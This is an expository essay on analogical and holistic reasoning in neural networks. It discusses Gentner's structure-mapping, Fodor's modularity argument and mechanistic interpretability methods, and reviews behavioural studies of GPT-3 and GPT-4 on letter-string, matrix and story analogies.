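# Explaining analogical and holistic reasoning in neural networks

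## What analogical and holistic reasoning are, and how researchers look inside a network

Analogical reasoning is reasoning from one situation to another because their parts are related in the same way, whether or not the parts themselves look alike. People use it to understand unfamiliar things. Many think of electric current as a flow of water, and teachers have long introduced the atom as a tiny solar system. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study it in artificial neural networks. These are programs that get their abilities from a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, now solve many analogy problems. Developers design the training but not the methods the models learn from it, so nobody can simply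 look up how the models solve these problems.

### Structure-mapping

This research still relies on the account of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner treats what a person knows about a situation as a set of statements about objects. A statement about one object ascribes an attribute, as in YELLOW(sun), and a statement about two or more objects expresses a relation, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Relations can also hold between statements, and Gentner calls these higher-order. For example, the claim that the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve relates one fact to another.

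In the analogy "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system," the solar system is the base, the familiar system from which the knowledge comes, and the atom is the target. The hearer pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron, then copies some, but not all, statements about the base to the target, swapping the names.

| Solar system | Atom | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Yes |
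| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Yes |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Yes |
| The attraction causes the revolving | The attraction causes the revolving | Yes (higher-order relation) |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | The nucleus is hotter than the electron | No (isolated relation) |
| The sun is yellow | The nucleus is yellow | No (attribute) |

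In Gentner's account, the hearer of an analogy drops the attributes, tries to keep the relations, and, when there are too many to keep, chooses those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. It explains why nobody takes the comparison between the solar system and the atom to be about temperature, even though HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) has the same form as MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet). Force, distance, mass and motion constrain one another, while the sun's temperature could change without affecting them. If the attraction between sun and planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to go round it. The corresponding quantities in the atom are connected in the same way: on the classical picture, the force in both systems falls with the square of the distance and equals each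 body's mass times its acceleration.

The sun and a nucleus have almost no attributes in common, so surface likeness cannot explain the analogy between the solar system and the atom. People do not judge analogies by counting shared features. Gentner points out that 3:6::2:4 does not seem a better analogy than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 resembles 2 more than it resembles 200, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first. A sunflower looks like the sun, but comparing the two explains nothing about planets. Gentner calls this kind of match "mere appearance". Our solar system and another star with its own planets share both attributes and relations, which makes their resemblance a literal similarity. Gentner treats the difference between literal similarity and analogy as a matter of degree.

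Surface similarity does affect whether a useful comparison comes to mind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue a case and could draw on popular films they had seen. When an analogous film resembled the case on the surface, 70 per cent of them used it, compared with 30 per cent when only the relations matched. People also find a mapping easier when the paired objects are similar. So a test in which surface similarity and relations lead to the same answer cannot show whether a solver, human or machine, is matching relations or surface features.

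### Three kinds of test item

The oldest format gives three terms and asks for a fourth. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, use items such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to ...". The solver has to find the relation in the first pair ("author of") and apply it to the third term, which gives George Orwell. But *1984* and Orwell's name occur together so often that a model might answer correctly without using the first pair. Lee and colleagues excluded any item that a model could complete from "1984 is to" alone, or with Jane Austen's name deleted. They also checked separately that the model could name the author of each book, since a wrong answer from a model that has never learned who wrote *1984* is not evidence about its analogical reasoning.

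The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed studying analogy with letter strings, which require no knowledge of the world beyond the order of the alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) gives an example in which abcd changes to abce and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter by its successor". The rule "replace the last letter by e", which gives ijke, is also logically possible, but the answer counted as correct is the one that people generally agree on. Experimenters can easily make the problems harder, for instance by changing the target to iijjkkll, where the solver has to see each doubled letter as one unit.

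Higher-order relations matter most in story analogies. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) uses story analogies from earlier experiments by Gentner and colleagues. The solver reads a source story and then chooses between two others. Both match the source in their simple relations, but only one shares its causal structure.

One of these problems, which Lewis and Mitchell print in full, is about a mule called Julius. He sees some pears on a window sill, suspects that they are rotten, and wants to get some to find out. He can't reach them and is disappointed. In one candidate story, a girl named Cindy suspects that some records in a shop are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and can't afford them. In the other, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then tells herself that they are probably boring anyway. Both candidates include the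 same girl, shop, records, price and disappointment, so word overlap is of little help in choosing between them. The first is the right answer because Cindy, like Julius, wants something in order to test her suspicion about it, whereas in the second she thinks badly of the records because she can't have them.

### Holistic reasoning

All these items put the two situations side by side, and Gentner's rules likewise start from statements that someone has already written out. Outside a test, nobody supplies a list of statements, and which facts matter depends on the comparison. The sun's temperature is irrelevant to a comparison with the atom but would be the main point of a comparison with a stove that heats a house.

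Holistic reasoning is this open kind, in which any available information may matter and the conclusion depends on how all of it fits together. Analogy is the standard example because the useful comparison can come from anything the reasoner knows.

The opposite is what philosophers of mind call an encapsulated system, which cannot use information stored elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates encapsulation with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made this contrast central to the subject, argued that reasoning that isn't encapsulated is hard to explain in terms of its parts.

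### What a transformer does

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). From the tokens so far, a transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given the input "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", it solves the analogy if the most probable continuation is "George" followed by "Orwell".

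Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the network has learned for that token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace the vector but computes something from it and adds the result. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

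where $a_{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_{\ell}$ is that of its feed-forward block, a smaller network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final readout step turns the vector at the last position into probabilities. The numbers that arise along the way for a particular input are the activations. The weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next and determine the computation.

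Each attention head copies selected information from some token positions to others, and the selection depends on what the vectors contain. In the Orwell item, the network has to produce the answer at the final token, "to", whose starting vector holds nothing about novels or their authors. Whatever the network extracts from "Jane Austen" and "1984" can reach that position only through attention heads. The heads can draw on any earlier position, and the network's design does not fix in advance which ones they will use.

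A network's weights start as random numbers. During training, the network processes many sequences, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how little probability the network gave to the correct next token. The same procedure works at very different scales. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, which reuses Gentner's solar-system example, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a transformer with a single layer, a single attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. Its training data consists entirely of invented facts three or four tokens long, and only the last token of each fact counts towards the loss.

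This procedure doesn't dictate how the network gets its answers, and the method it ends up with can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, which handles numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and a list of correct sums would not have revealed it.

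### Tools for looking inside

A behavioural method compares a network's answers across controlled inputs without looking inside it, as the story problems do. A mechanistic method studies the internal states and operations that cause the answers. Sharkey and colleagues divide one version of this work into three steps: taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is difficult because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something identifiable. Researchers can also start from a concept, such as "author of", and search for where the network represents it.

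Researchers usually do this search with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information out of activations. To look for "author of", they would record the activations at the second term of many analogies, label each with its relation, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize probes for detecting correlations, which need not be causes.

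A probe can also succeed by picking up a simple cue instead of the knowledge it is meant to detect. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) searched Augustine's sermons for rhetorical parallels, lines built on one pattern such as "health might be wounded, life might die". Probes on a small Llama 3 model ranked the candidate lines with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, while Llama 3 models given the task as a prompt scored between 0.17 and 0.18. This gap may not mean that the models hold knowledge they fail to express. Parallel lines usually stand close together, and a ranking based only on distance in the text, without activations, scored 0.98, so the probes may have picked up little more than nearness. McGovern and colleagues had also shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this cue, so the probes and the prompted models weren't tested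 on quite the same task.

Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. One method, patching, replaces activations from one input with those from another to see how the answer changes. Suppose a model completes the Orwell item correctly, and also completes "Persuasion is to Anne Elliot as 1984 is to" with "Winston Smith", because Anne Elliot is the heroine of *Persuasion* and the relation is now "main character of". A researcher could record the activations at "Anne Elliot", insert them at "Jane Austen" in the first prompt, and let the model finish its computation. If the answer changes from Orwell to Winston Smith, those activations contain enough information to change the answer. The result would not show what form that information takes, because the patch transfers everything else about Anne Elliot along with the relation. It also would not rule out other ways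 for the network to reach the same answer.

In ablation, researchers remove or disable a component and check whether the network still succeeds. Lee and colleagues use a related method, attention knockout, which blocks the last token from drawing on a chosen earlier position. A failure after ablation shows that the network needed the component on those inputs, but not what the component contributed. If the network still succeeds, the component isn't necessarily irrelevant, because other parts may do the same job.

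With the logit lens, the researcher applies the network's final readout to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional answer without altering any activations. If "George" already ranks first at that layer, the activations there point towards the right word, but this does not show how the network arrived at it or that the later layers depend on it. If an unrelated word ranks first, the researcher can conclude little, because the readout fits the last layer and middle layers may hold the same information in another form. Patchscopes, an extension of patching that Lee and colleagues also use, partly avoids this problem. The researcher inserts the activation into a second prompt, written to get the model to describe in words whatever stands at that position.

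Researchers use these tools to address two questions. The first is what produces the network's answer. The network might produce "George Orwell" by extracting a relation from the first pair and applying it to the second, or by recalling a stored link between a title and a name, which would give the same answer without any analogy. The second question is when an account of the process is good enough to count as an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues accept an account if knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Even if a probe and a patch both succeed on the Orwell item, a researcher could still be unable to predict what the same network will do with the mule and the pears.

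## Whether a global process can be explained by its parts

A researcher who can explain the Orwell item but not the mule and the pears may just need more time, but Jerry Fodor suspected that some processes would remain unexplained however long researchers worked. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that psychologists could hope to understand the systems that work in isolation from the rest of the mind, such as vision, but had little hope of understanding the one that reasons. Fodor was writing about people, but several current doubts about explaining language models by their parts rest on similar reasoning, so it matters which steps of his argument are sound.

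### Fodor's argument

The first premise is about perception. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, introduces it with the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even if you are certain he would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Perception is more sophisticated than a reflex because it has to infer what is out there from incomplete signals, but Fodor thinks it is cut off from the person's beliefs in much the same way. He pictures a module as a special-purpose computer that can use only its own database and the input from the senses. Psychologists can therefore study a module without a theory of the rest of the mind.

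The second premise is that belief formation isn't like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives two properties that Fodor thought set it apart. Belief formation is isotropic, which means that in principle anything a person already believes can count for or against a new belief. A gardener whose tomatoes keep dying may find the reason in a neighbour's new fence or in a half-forgotten chemistry lesson. It is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which means that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. In Fodor's example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates someone's plans if they mean to sail to Chicago but not if they mean to fly, so its effect can't be determined from the thought alone.

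Fodor concluded from these premises that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it. He called this the first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science.

Fodor lists holism and a "passion for the analogical" among the most characteristic and puzzling features of higher thought. He says that the higher a cognitive process is, the more it depends on combining information from domains that don't look alike. The comparison of the atom with the solar system fits that description. A module for reasoning about atoms would have a database about atoms, and nobody compiling that database in advance would have included planets.

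Fodor took everyday thinking to work like scientific discovery on a small scale, and in science a finding in one field can overturn a theory in another. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends an amended version of this view against Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels, who deny that the comparison with science is useful. A scientific community can spend decades checking a theory against everything else it knows, but a person deciding whether to take an umbrella can't. So everyday thinking may be much less global than Fodor's model implies.

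Some critics reject the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers among those who hold that the whole mind, including reasoning, is modular. They think Fodor mistook a collection of specialised systems, such as one for everyday physics and one for spotting cheats, for a single open system.

Even if both premises are granted, the law doesn't follow, because the premises are about what a process depends on and the law is about what researchers can find out. Whether a cargo ship is overloaded depends on every crate aboard, and any crate could make the difference, yet a clerk can settle the question by keeping a running total of the weights, and can explain how he did it. For the law to hold, belief formation would have to lack any such shortcut. Fodor later offered a reason to think it has none. He understood computation as responding only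 to the local form of a representation, which stays the same whatever surrounds it, and a property like simplicity can't be found in that local form. *Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor's later book, treats this worry about global properties as no real problem, but considers a second worry, about how a thinker determines what is relevant, a serious open research question. The ship example supports that division, because adding up the weights is easy once the clerk knows that weight is what matters.

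Murphy (2019), in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*, goes further and says that events have refuted the law. He grants that central processes may be messier than perceptual ones, but points to large advances since 1983 in the study of decision making and of analogy itself. This seems about half right for analogy. Gentner's theory explains much about how people match two situations once both are in front of them, but it doesn't cover the isotropic part, which is finding the comparison among everything a person knows. The experiment with the films does deal with finding, but it doesn't explain how the search works.

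### Compact theories and messy ones

The vision scientist David Marr had drawn a related distinction a few years earlier, but he located the obstacle to explanation elsewhere. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the theory of a computation, meaning what is computed and why, from the algorithms that carry it out. The Fourier transform has one well-understood theory and several algorithms, including one that uses lenses and light. Marr says that a problem that can be separated in this way has a Type 1 theory. The small network that learned clock arithmetic turned out to be an example. Once researchers recognised the Fourier transform in it, they could explain briefly what it was computing.

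Other problems may have only what Marr calls a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding. Only a few of the forces on the chain are decisive at any moment, but most are decisive at some stage, so a theory that omits any of them will be wrong somewhere. The best work in 1977 simulated all the forces together. Neural networks such as DeepMind's AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting folded shapes, but they haven't provided a short theory of folding.

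Marr's distinction between problems with and without a Type 1 theory does not match Fodor's distinction between global and modular processes. The overloaded ship is a global problem with a Type 1 theory. Separating a figure from its background is an early step in vision that Fodor would assign to a module, but Marr thought it might be a mixture of several subproblems with no single theory behind it. If he was right, a process can be isolated from the rest of the mind and still lack a single theory. The number and strength of the interactions within a process would then matter more for explaining it than how much information it can draw on.

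Marr also saw that researchers can't easily tell which type of problem they have. Failing to find a compact theory doesn't prove that there isn't one, and a large program that works may hide the key idea among small practical decisions. He put most of the field's early programs, including Evans's program for solving analogy problems, in an awkward middle position, either too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories or too complicated for how poorly they performed. A modern language model is an extreme case of the large program that works. It solves many analogy problems, but its success doesn't show whether a compact theory underlies the solution.

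The opposite mistake is to accept a neat theory too soon. Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of the images differ. This fitted much of the data, but Julesz later found textures that differed in those statistics yet that people couldn't tell apart. Marr preferred a messier account involving several grouping processes, and warned that a theory can predict performance very often and still be wrong about what produces it. Likewise, a tidy rule for analogies may fit most of a model's answers but have undiscovered exceptions and be wrong about how the model produces those answers.

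### Systems that divide and systems that don't

Marr allowed for a spectrum between his two types. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had described something similar in 1962, which he called "near decomposability", and the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson later used the idea in their work on scientific explanation. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions are strong within parts and weak between them, so over short periods each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there.

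Suppose that two shopkeepers start with 100 euros each and spend half of their cash every day. Some of that spending goes to the other's shop, and neither has any other customers. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their holdings on day $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of each one's cash that reaches the other, then

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + \varepsilon y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}y_t + \varepsilon x_t$$

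An analyst who studies the first shopkeeper alone ignores the second term. She predicts 50 euros after one day and about 10 cents after ten. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the true figures are 51 euros and about 12 cents. Her relative error starts small and grows slowly, so the shopkeepers can be analysed separately reasonably well. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, each shopkeeper still has 100 euros after ten days, when she predicts 10 cents. She could not find out why the money lasts by studying either shop in isolation. It lasts because each shopkeeper earns whatever the other spends, which is a short explanation that still refers to the parts.

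The second case shows how much can depend on what "explaining by parts" means. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston thinks the philosophical dispute has gone wrong on this point. He says that many critics of explanation by parts, whom he calls holists, observe that what a part does can change with context, or can depend on closely timed interactions with other parts or on the layout of the whole network. They conclude that the system can't be usefully taken apart and that scientists need a different kind of explanation. One of them, Rathkopf, gives the example of diseases, which spread quickly through networks that have tight clusters and short paths between any two members. That pattern is a property of the network and doesn't appear in a description of any single patient.

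Burnston accepts the observations but rejects the inference. He argues that they refute only atomism, the view that a part's function can be stated with little reference to the surrounding system and that these fixed functions explain the whole. He proposes contextualist decomposition instead, in which a part's function may vary with context, and other parts may help determine it, but researchers can still identify that function within a given context. For example, spending half of one's cash drains the money in the first pair of shops but keeps it circulating in the second.

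This view suits transformers, where what an attention head does varies with the input. But if every new input counts as a new context, a contextualist can describe any behaviour afterwards and predict none of it. Burnston answers that researchers should look for the principles of organisation that determine which function a part has and when. In his example from neuroscience, modulating a signal may allow the same circuit to serve several functions. For a language model, the equivalent would be a rule for predicting on which inputs a head will copy the relation in an analogy and on which it will do something else.

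### Taking a network apart to understand the whole

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook direct the holist's complaint about losing sight of the whole at methods that explain single decisions, for instance by highlighting which features of an input mattered most. They argue that no number of these explanations will add up to an account of how the system works. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, locating each one, interfering with it, and then putting the pieces back together. The aim is to find the system's functional organisation, meaning how its components work together to produce what it does.

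Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing hadn't led anyone to expect this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why the model relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP would do with other labels. It is a success for the approach, but a small one, because it explains only one kind of error through one kind of neuron. Researchers would need many more such findings, and an account of how they interact, before claiming to know how CLIP works as a whole.

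Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should not expect all such findings to fit into one correct breakdown of the network. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step in a larger mechanism or explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels, and neither level is the single correct one. They want researchers to judge a breakdown of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This standard still rules out many breakdowns, since one that predicts nothing fails for every purpose. But two different accounts of how a model solves an analogy might both pass, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know the one way the model does it.

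### The complexity objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the most direct attack on this programme. They class neural networks with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that a few of the same components wouldn't show. Meteorologists don't predict rain by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no better reason to explain a language model by tracking neurons and circuits.

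They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits into a paragraph, or roughly a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, somebody could probably have built a much smaller model. An explanation can leave things out, but they expect it to leave out the rare and awkward cases, where much of the danger lies.

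The size argument counts against explaining everything in one paragraph, but few researchers are trying to do that. Instructions for looking something up in an encyclopaedia can fit in a paragraph even though its contents can't. A language model might likewise combine an enormous store of facts with a fairly compact method for carrying a relation from one pair of words to another. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether it does. The clock-arithmetic network shows only that this can happen on a small scale.

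The comparison with the weather is also weak evidence against explaining a global process by its parts. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, but they still explain a storm by its parts, such as fronts and areas of low pressure, and by how these interact. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism for this reason, since a mechanistic explanation does not have to use the smallest parts. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Those patterns are also parts, only larger. The remaining disagreement is over where to start and how far down to go. Hendrycks and Hiscott are content to control a pattern without knowing how the network computes it. That may well be enough to make a model more honest, but it would not explain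 how the model solved the problem about the mule.

As for rare cases, the apple labelled "phone" is one, and there it was the look inside that made sense of the failure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from the track record is harder to answer. They review a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features from activations, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

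A contextualist can say that BERT's neuron and Chinchilla's components had different functions in different contexts, but that would be more convincing if somebody had predicted the change beforehand. These results show that a part's apparent function on one set of inputs is weak evidence about its function on others. They can't show that explanation by parts is impossible because, as Marr argued about theories, failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

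### Do Fodor's premises hold for transformers?

Fodor's premises were about human minds, so whether they apply to a transformer has to be inferred from how transformers work. The answer seems to differ between the text in the model's context and the knowledge stored in its weights.

With the text, a transformer looks about as open as Fodor could have asked. In the standard design, an attention head at position $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including its own, and turns the scores into weights:

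$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head then copies from each position in proportion to its weight, which is never quite zero. The weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others, because those scores appear in the denominator. If two positions have equal scores and the rest are negligible, each of the two gets a weight of about a half. If a third position has the same score, each of the three gets about a third.

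This undermines Fodor's later argument that computation responds only to local form. After a few layers, the vector at the word "wind" can differ according to whether the traveller in the text is sailing or flying, so the surroundings have become part of the representation that the next layer works on. It doesn't follow that the network weighs them sensibly. But the obstacle that Fodor described, a computation that can't register context at all, isn't there. (Whether a network can *learn* a task whose answer depends on everything at once is a different question, and one with formal results of its own.)

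Full access to the input doesn't make everything a model knows equally available, because attention runs over positions in the text, and what the model learned in training isn't at any of those positions. For example, a prompt might ask why electrons stay near the nucleus without mentioning planets. No attention head can copy the solar system from that prompt, so the weights have to produce it, and they will do so only if the activations at some layer are of the right kind. If the useful fact emerges in a late layer, the earlier layers have already finished with that token and can't use the fact unless the model outputs it as text and then processes it as input.

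Uneven recall doesn't show that a network isn't isotropic, because Fodor's claim was about what can be relevant in principle. People don't have equal access to their own knowledge either. In the film experiment, most of them didn't use the helpful film when it shared only relations with their case, so the same argument would imply that people aren't isotropic.

The Quinean property is harder to find in a transformer. Fodor meant that a thinker favours one belief over another because the resulting system is simpler or needs less revision. Nothing in the design of a transformer makes it compare whole systems of belief before it produces a token. In many models every weight takes part in computing every answer, but that makes each answer depend on the whole system only in a trivial sense. Training scores the network as a whole, but only on how well it predicts text.

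Researchers can test how freely a model draws on its stored knowledge. They would first check that the model can state certain facts when asked, then give it problems that those facts would help solve, without mentioning the facts. Only some of the problems would resemble the facts on the surface. Lee and colleagues did the first step when they checked separately that a model knew who wrote each book. If a model regularly failed to use facts it knew when a problem did not resemble them on the surface, its reasoning would be partly encapsulated in practice, which on Fodor's view would make it easier to explain.

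Researchers also have an advantage over the psychologists Fodor had in mind, because they can record every activation while a network works on a problem, change one, and run the same problem again. Those psychologists could do nothing like this with a person, so Fodor's pessimism is weak evidence about how far such experiments can get.

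## Behavioural experiments on analogy and abstraction

Researchers first studied analogy in language models the way psychologists study it in people, by setting analogy problems and scoring the answers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, did surprisingly well on these problems, and much of this work is part of a single dispute over whether it was matching relations or benefiting from the problems' resemblance to its training text.

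### GPT-3 and the students

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the dispute with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in a journal in 2023. They gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, without training it on any of them, and compared it mostly with students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

For the letter strings, 57 students attempted 28 problems each. The simplest problems used one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter by its successor, deleting a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. Harder ones also altered the target, for instance by doubling or reversing its letters, and some combined three alterations. GPT-3 did better than the students on average, with an odds ratio of 1.76. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers, so if the students had solved half of the problems, this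 ratio would put GPT-3 at about 64 per cent. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across problem types.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu also invented a test, digit matrices, so that its items couldn't have been in GPT-3's training data. In one matrix the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank, and the answer is 9. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, though the best student got everything right. On the stories from Gentner's experiments, students did better than GPT-3, and 15 of the 54 picked the right story every time. When the source story and the candidates had different characters and objects, GPT-3's preference for the right story was too weak to rule out guessing. GPT-4 did better.

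A smaller experiment dealt with finding a useful comparison, the part of analogy that Gentner's theory leaves open. In a classic problem, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 didn't find this unaided, but it did after reading a story about a general who splits up his army and sends small groups to a fortress along different roads. When the prompt also included two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution again until it was told to consider the earlier stories. People behave in much the same way. Still, choosing among three stories in a prompt is very different from searching everything one knows, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu noted that GPT-3 has no memory of past episodes to search.

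### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned from examples of them. They reasoned that a general ability should also work with an invented alphabet, as long as the prompt lists it. Their alphabet, written here without spaces, was xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. In the new alphabet, n comes right after t, so the rule is still "replace the last letter by its successor". The letter after c in this alphabet is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver that used the ordinary alphabet instead would answer p d i d.

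| Procedure | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the successor in the alphabet given | i j k m | p d i s |
| Take the successor in the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | p d i d |
| Copy the new letter from the example | i j k e | p d i n |

With the ordinary alphabet, the rule and the shortcut produce the same answer. The shuffled alphabet separates them.

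Hodel and West also widened the step in their problems from one letter to two. Each of 121 students at the University of Washington solved 18 problems, six with the original design, six with the wider step, and six with both the wider step and the shuffled alphabet. The students did about equally well on all three versions. With both changes in place, GPT-3 fell below 10 per cent on four of the six problem types. On the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, it stayed in roughly the range reported originally. Hodel and West suggest that these two were easier because the answer uses only letters already in the string, whereas the other types require the solver to find a new letter in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-3's results on these two types also make it unlikely that the odd prompt simply confused it.

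### Variants by Lewis and Mitchell

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of symbols. They tested 136 people and three OpenAI models. To check whether the models could follow the order of the new alphabets, they asked for the letter after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 99 per cent of the time in every kind of alphabet. GPT-3 was right only 76 to 85 per cent of the time when letters were out of their usual place, so some of its failures on the analogies may have come from not following that order.

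In their longer paper, Lewis and Mitchell increased the number of human participants to 263 and added problems with altered targets. The accuracies below are averages over the ordinary and the invented alphabets.

| Alterations to the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

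On the simplest problems, people did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the ordinary one, while the models did worse, especially with symbols. This is the clearest result in the dispute. The harder problems are less informative because people failed most of them too. With three alterations, neither people nor models did well with any alphabet, so a strange alphabet could not lower their scores much. The near-tie between people and GPT-3 in the second row is also misleading. Only the figure for people includes symbol alphabets, on which they did much worse once the target was altered. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on symbols.

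The study changed the digit matrices in two ways and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people. When the blank was moved from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent and GPT-3.5's fell just as far, while people's rose from 72 to 77. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect, with GPT-4 scoring 79 per cent and people 70.

Symbols badly hurt performance on the letter strings but not on the matrices. One likely reason is that Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out matrices in which the numbers go up or down, since symbols have no natural order. The remaining matrices depend only on which entries are the same and which differ. Deleting a repeated letter, one of Hodel and West's exceptions, also depends only on sameness. The models seem to have coped with unfamiliar items as long as they didn't need an order they had only just been given. This doesn't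 explain why moving the blank hurt the models, because the digits kept their usual order. It may have hurt them because they write from left to right, and an answer in the middle of the matrix doesn't simply continue the text as an answer in the last cell does.

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 and 245 people on 18 story analogy problems. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order. GPT-4's overall score was higher, at 86 per cent, but some of it evidently came from a preference for the first option.

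Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a clue in the wording. Of the two stories about Cindy and the records, the correct one follows the story of the mule almost sentence by sentence. For example, the mule thinks that the pears seem rotten, and Cindy thinks that the records look bad. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4 fell to 72 per cent and people to 70, so both had probably used the clue. GPT-4 dropped more, but with so few stories the difference could be chance.

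### Was it only a problem with counting?

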